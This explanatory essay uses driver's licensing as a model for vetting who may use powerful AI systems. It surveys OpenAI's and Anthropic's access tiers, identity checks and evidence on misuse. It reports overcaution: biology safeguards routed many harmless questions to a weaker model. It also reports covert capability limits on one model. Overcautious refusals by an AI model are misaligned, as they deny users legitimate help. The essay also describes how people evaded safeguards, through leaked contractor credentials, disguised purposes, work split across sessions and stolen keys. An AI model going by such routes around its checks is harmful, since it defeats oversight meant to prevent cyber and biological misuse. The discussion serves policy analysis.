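In 1994, California began to require proof of legal presence for a driver's license, which left many immigrants driving without one. A 2013 law let undocumented immigrants get licenses, and the state issued them more than 600,000 in 2015, the first year the law was in force.

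*Providing driver's licenses to unauthorized immigrants in California improves traffic safety* (Lueders, Hainmueller and Lawrence, 2017) compared changes in accidents between counties where the state's licensing law led to many new licenses and counties where it led to few. It found no discernible effect on the total number of accidents or the rate of fatal ones, but the rate of hit-and-run accidents fell. *Should States Give Driver's Licenses to Unauthorized Residents?* (Stanford Graduate School of Business) puts the decrease at about 4,000 hit-and-run accidents in 2015.

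This is probably because most of the new license holders had already been driving. Before the law, a driver who stayed at the scene of an accident risked losing the car or even being deported. A licensed driver had less to fear from waiting for the police. According to Stanford's account, drivers who were not at fault saved an estimated $3.5 million in property damage, and an estimated $17 million in costs moved to the drivers who were responsible.

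The accident results are also evidence against the licensing tests, but only weak evidence. New drivers in California have to pass a knowledge test and a road test, and if testing greatly improved people who were already driving, accidents might have fallen where many of them got licenses. However, the new license holders were a small share of the state's drivers and the study covered a single year, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement among them.

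Researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions about how safely undocumented immigrants drive, and neither conclusion is well supported. Denning reports in *Study Suggests that Licensing Unauthorized Immigrants Improves Traffic Safety* that Lueders and colleagues wrote that there was "no empirical support" for the claim that these immigrants are less careful drivers. But if the same people drove the same cars before and after the licensing law, accidents would have stayed level however safely they drove. Brar had argued in 2012 that undocumented drivers were as dangerous as other unlicensed drivers, because the relative risk of unlicensed drivers did not fall after the 1994 law added more immigrants to the group. But there were so few crashes that this risk varied between 1.8 and 4.1 from year to year, which would have hidden all but a large change. Brar also did not know how many of the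 unlicensed drivers were immigrants.

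## Vetting the users of powerful AI systems

Some AI models are now so good at finding security holes or designing proteins that their developers do not offer the full version to everyone. Instead, they use vetted access, giving a model or capability only to users whose identity, purpose or qualifications they have checked. A proposal for an "AI driver's licence" would go further and require everyone who uses an advanced system to have a license.

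### Developers, computing customers and users

A government could require companies to get a license before building or releasing a model above some level of capability. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has called for an agency with this power. The nearest equivalent on the roads is approving a new car model before it goes on sale. A government could also require companies that rent out computing power to check their largest customers, since training a powerful model takes a great many chips. This would be more like requiring an engine supplier to ask what a buyer is building.

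A user license, the close parallel to a driver's license, applies to a person or organization that operates a model somebody else built. It addresses the danger that even a licensed developer's customer might misuse the model, for example to break into a bank. But checking customers does not protect against a model that behaves dangerously even when a careful person uses it.

### Two proposals for licensing users

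The "AI driver's licence" proposal dates from when GPT-4o was among the strongest models. It would cover every system in the high-risk category of the European Union's AI Act. An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization would set the requirements, and independent organizations would test applicants and issue the licenses. Governments would audit the issuers and penalize AI companies that failed to check whether their customers had a license.

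Applicants would prove their identity, study ethics and safety, and pass an exam, all online. This would take an estimated five to twelve hours and cost little. One license would cover every type of advanced system and normally last for life. The proposal omits background checks because they would cost more and delay the scheme, although it cites research linking checks on American gun buyers with 15 percent fewer homicides.

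The coverage matches the danger poorly. The high-risk category depends largely on what a system is for, such as healthcare or law enforcement, so it could include a hospital's diagnostic software and miss a general-purpose model that can plan an attack on a power grid. The exam is also unlikely to stop malicious users, one of the proposal's main targets, because a fraudster can learn the right answers to ethics questions. The proposal also expects the cheapest and most convenient licenses to be the most popular. In Delhi, people who could not drive got licenses through a market in convenient ones, so much would depend on the audits.

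An essay in TIME takes the American military as its model. Service members must complete courses, apprenticeships or oral exams before they may steer a ship or fire a weapon. The requirements depend on how complicated and lethal the equipment is, and on how much the person may decide alone. Units must qualify too; an aircraft carrier and its air wing, for instance, must show that they can work together. Even a qualified officer must ask the captain before launching certain weapons.

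For AI, this would mean vetting and training individuals, qualifying their organizations separately, and limiting who may authorize the most serious decisions. People doing especially dangerous work, such as designing biological agents, could each have a unique number, like a driver's license number, so that courts and professional bodies could trace misuse to them. The essay suggests that agencies first collect reports of harm and then test different rules in different places. Researchers could then compare the results, as they did with graduated licensing across American states, if the misuse is common enough to count.

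The essay concedes that qualifications "may only complicate, not necessarily prevent bad actors intent on harm," but argues that the alternative is to rely entirely on engineering rules, which are also slow and bureaucratic and never enough on their own.

### How AI companies check users

Early checks were fairly simple. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced an identity check for organizations that use its models through their own software. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that the check verified the organization, not the individual users. The next month Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that it exempted some users from its filters on dangerous biology. Staff first checked by hand that the organization was legitimate, followed company policy and kept its information secure.

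The companies added stricter checks as their models improved. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, and limited it to about 40 companies so that they could strengthen their security before a wider release. It later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. The latest version comes in two forms, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Ordinary customers can use Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas. Vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences can use Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model. An earlier version, Mythos 5, was unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a set of American organizations only after the American government approved.

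Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a support page updated in October 2026, describes three tiers of access for cybersecurity work. OpenAI's program, Daybreak, has two. OpenAI launched it in May 2026 and added the tiers in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
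| Anthropic, Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations | No default limit |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks, writing attack tools | Organizations | 75 |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorized test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 |
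| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Much the same as Defense Access | Adults and organizations | None stated |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorized security tests | Organizations | None stated |

Approved users get fewer refusals, but both companies keep some safeguards. Anthropic bans extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data in every tier.

A firm that clients pay to attack their systems can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognized accreditation or recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A small firm without these needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, public information about its services, and a recent contract, report or client reference. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Applicants must also attest to security measures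 such as background checks. These rules are closer to the military model than to the "AI driver's licence" because they cover organizations as well as people, specify who may authorize a risky act, and require no exam on using AI safely.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires organizations to show that their research fits their institutional mission. They must name someone to watch for insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind, its specialized life sciences model, to qualified American businesses in April 2026 and to eligible organizations worldwide in September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

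Individuals have to prove who they are. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for a physical, government-issued photo ID, such as a driver's license, and sometimes a live selfie. Digital licenses are not accepted. OpenAI refuses Daybreak to anyone whose verification shows they are under 18. It also requires individual members to register a physical security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful. Members who don't register one return to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

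A company can take access away more easily than a government can revoke a driver's license. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion," if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologized and let them reapply, but did not guarantee approval.

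Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. Second attempts weaken this kind of screening, much as retakes weaken a driving test, because a dishonest applicant can use the week to produce better evidence.

### Results so far

No published study seems to measure whether vetted access reduces harm. Most available figures are counts of what companies caught. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Like the thousands of revocations in Massachusetts in the 1920s, this figure shows that enforcement was active, but not how much harm it prevented. The bans cover every kind of rule violation, and one person may have had many accounts.

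Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, data theft and the development of weapons software. Almost all of them used the company's less capable models. The only case involving a Fable or Mythos model was one of distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

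That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for vetting users. Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects. Fable was new in June, so it was available for only the last few months of the period. It was also open to ordinary customers, so if criminals failed to misuse it, the reason was its safeguards or the short time they had, not checks on who they were.

A leak of Anthropic's Mythos model shows how people can get around the checks. A handful of people in a private online chat reportedly gained access on the day it was announced (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, 2026). One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined that person's credentials with details from another company's data breach to work out where the model was. They reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said nothing indicated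 that the activity had spread beyond the contractor (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 approved companies probably had access, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. Unlike a driver's license, which covers one person, approval for a company can cover everybody with a login. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users should reduce this problem in its higher tiers.

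Thieves can also steal an approved customer's credentials. Anthropic's report describes a case in which criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The verification program now requires customers to replace such keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting them for Defense Access on December 15, 2026. A seven-day limit would have cut the criminals' access to a week at most, unless they could also steal the replacement key.

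OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse." A company could test an extra check by randomly assigning it to half of its borderline applicants, admitting everyone who would have been admitted without it, and seeing whether those who did badly on it later broke more rules. Serious attackers are so rare that few, if any, would appear in the sample, but the company would learn whether the check predicts rule-breaking.

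### Inexperience and bad intent

Driving rules for beginners mostly address inexperience. New drivers do not want to crash, so they and their examiners both want them to become competent. Much of the vetting of AI users is meant to identify people who intend harm, and those people have good reason to deceive the examiner. Training can make them more dangerous. A professional certificate in breaking into computer systems is good evidence that someone works in security, but weak evidence of what they will attack.

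Anthropic's misuse cases show how applicants might disguise themselves. A user in China who was writing specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon posed as an American defense manufacturer. A group in Yemen hid the purpose of its missile software and split the work across many sessions. A Russian buyer of military and civilian goods made requests that looked ordinary individually.

Intent is especially hard to judge in biology, because the people asking may be real scientists. Five of Anthropic's cases involved researchers whose work could have helped to develop biological weapons, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The researchers evaded regional blocks and obscured the purpose of their research, McPhillips reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Such a person might have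 a genuine passport, post and laboratory. The evasion is suspicious, but even after an investigation Anthropic could describe only what the work might lead to.

The comparison with driving works better for accidents. The TIME essay mentions lawyers who prepare briefs with ChatGPT without understanding its limits. Training might help them, though the randomized trials of driver education suggest not expecting much from a short course. Having a more experienced colleague approve high-stakes work seems more promising, since learner drivers rarely crash while an adult supervises them.

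### What staged access can do

Graduated licensing suits new drivers because they become safer with practice. An inexperienced AI user may also become safer, but a malicious one only becomes more capable. Waiting periods would give a company time to build a record on each user, but patient attackers can keep their records clean. One group in Anthropic's report, based in Russia, opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began work on an attack-drone swarm in mid-May. Eight of its nine accounts did only ordinary freelance work. A month or two of probation would probably have found nothing against any of the nine accounts.

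The companies' tiers depend on the job, so they are more like separate licenses for cars and trucks than the stages of graduated licensing. An organization can apply for Red Team Access immediately, and receives a lower tier only while it waits for a decision.

Releasing a model in stages can still reduce risk in a way that has no close parallel in driving. If defenders get the model first, they can repair their software before attackers get anything similar. Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Drivers who are licensed later may still crash, but if attackers have to wait a few months, the weakness they needed may be fixed by then. This depends on defenders using the time, and plenty of old software has nobody to repair it.

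### Refusing requests, and models nobody controls

AI companies run their models on computers they control, so they can refuse a single request, send it to a weaker model or close the account. No road authority has this kind of control over driving, since a suspended driver may still have a car. A user whose account is closed loses access to the model, at least under that name. The company therefore does not have to rely entirely on the judgment it made when the user applied.

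An AI company's judgment of individual requests can be poor. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85 percent in testing. Most of the earlier switches must therefore have involved questions that the company now thinks Fable can safely answer, such as what a lab result means. Vetting can reduce this problem, because a company that knows it is dealing with a hospital laboratory can answer a question that it might refuse from a stranger.

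None of these controls work on an open-weight model, because anyone can download its files and run it without an account or an identity check. In one of Anthropic's cases, a weapons researcher in China was already running a second model on an internal network alongside Claude. The Yemeni group had built simulation tools that worked offline, so losing its Claude accounts may only have slowed it down.

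Suppose that 70 percent of attempted misuse takes place on services that check their users, and the other 30 percent on open-weight models and services with no checks. Suppose also that the checks stop 90 percent of the attempts on the services that use them.

misuse that remains = 1 − (share covered × share stopped) = 1 − (0.70 × 0.90) = 0.37

Of every 100 attempts, the checks stop 63 and miss 7, and the other 30 never meet a check.

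| Invented scheme | Attempts that remain, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Checks cover 70% and stop 90% | 37 |
| Checks cover 70% and stop 99% | 31 |
| Checks cover 90% and stop 90% | 19 |
| Checks cover 70% and stop 90%, but half of the blocked attempts succeed on an unchecked service | 69 |

Making the checks nearly perfect helps less than extending them to more services, because most of the benefit disappears if blocked users can easily go elsewhere. But the harm may fall by more than the number of attempts, because an attacker who settles for a weaker model may achieve less.

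Users can also move from one careful company to another. American drivers who lost a license in one state used to get a new one in the next, and a central register only partly solved the problem. Anthropic reports that it tells other companies when it finds the same people using several platforms. This helps with the groups it has investigated, but it does not let every company look up each new applicant. A register for that purpose would need a reliable way to identify people across companies, such as the unique number that TIME suggests. It would also need a good way to correct mistakes, because one wrong entry could shut a person out of every major service.

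### Frequent crashes and a single catastrophe

When a law reduces teenagers' crashes by 20 percent, researchers can measure the benefit within a few years. They should be able to do the same for safeguards against common kinds of AI misuse, such as fraud, but not for safeguards against a highly destructive attack that might happen once or never.

Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 1 percent a year, and vetting cuts it by a fifth, to 0.8 percent. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 18.2 to 14.8 percent. If the catastrophe could kill millions of people, that reduction would be very valuable. But the most likely outcome is no catastrophe with or without vetting, so 20 years of data could not show whether the policy worked. Evidence would have to come from more frequent events, such as near misses or staged attempts to get past the checks.

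Persistent attackers make a modest level of protection less useful. If the checks block each attempt with a probability of 90 percent, and attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting through at least once:

1 − 0.90^10 = 0.65

Blocking nine out of ten frauds would be an excellent result, but the same success rate could be inadequate against one determined group that wants a biological weapon. The group could keep trying unless the company recognizes it after its first failure and keeps it out. Even with access, the group would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

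The size of the possible harm can justify strict checks on who uses a few dangerous capabilities, even without the kind of evidence that supports graduated licensing. It is a much weaker argument for licensing every chatbot user, because most never use those capabilities.

### Privacy, exclusion and market power

When Anthropic introduced its checks in April 2026, some users objected to handing over identity documents because they worried that the company might store their data and use it for other purposes, TechRadar reported. Anthropic says that it does not train models on the ID and selfie images, and that an outside firm, Persona, holds them. Anthropic can still look at the records, for example during an appeal, and may have to disclose them under a valid legal demand.

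Monitoring may be a greater intrusion than the identity check. A road authority knows who has a license but keeps no record of each trip. Anthropic keeps data on Mythos use for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse, although some customers are exempt. It is also developing a system that would keep the data on the customer's side.

Companies can check some facts without learning who the user is. Anthropic, for example, checks ages through a firm called Yoti, which deletes the person's documents and reports only a pass or a fail. The same approach might work for professional qualifications. But an anonymous pass does not help a court trace misuse or stop a banned person from returning. The best compromise is probably to require full identification only for the most dangerous capabilities.

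Vetting also excludes people with good reasons to use a model. Independent researchers cannot apply for Anthropic's two higher cybersecurity tiers or for OpenAI's biology program, and Daybreak is not available in every region. In August 2026, Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its weaker Opus models while it worked with the US government on an access program. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" whose work is beneficial.

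Because malicious applicants are rare, even an accurate check would turn away far more honest applicants than malicious ones. If one applicant in 10,000 is malicious, a check that refuses 90 percent of malicious applicants and 2 percent of honest ones would refuse about 220 honest applicants for each malicious one.

The companies have taken some steps to limit the harm from restricting access. Independent researchers can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Rejected applicants keep the ordinary models, so they lose less than someone who can't drive to work, but the loss is still serious for a scientist whose competitors have the stronger model.

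The objection about market power is harder to answer, because the companies that grant access also have commercial interests in who gets it. Anthropic requires customers to get separate approval for each security service they offer with its vetted models, and does not yet allow products that let outside customers prompt the model. These rules have a good safety reason, since an approved firm could otherwise pass its access on to people nobody has checked. But Anthropic also sells its own security product, which runs on Mythos 5.2.

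The rules should at least be public, whatever their purpose, because users cannot challenge a restriction they do not know about. Anthropic, for example, secretly limited Claude Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, then dropped the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage," as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026).

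Competition offers some protection against wrongful bans, since someone whom Anthropic refuses can apply to OpenAI. A shared list of banned users would make bans effective but weaken that protection. Independent licensing bodies, as in the "AI driver's licence" proposal, would remove the AI companies' conflict of interest but could fall under the influence of established professionals who want to keep out rivals, as the carriage drivers of Pasadena did in 1902.

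An independent appeal would be a smaller change. AI companies could still cut off a suspicious user immediately, as the 1926 model act let officials do with dangerous drivers, but someone outside the company would hear the user's appeal.
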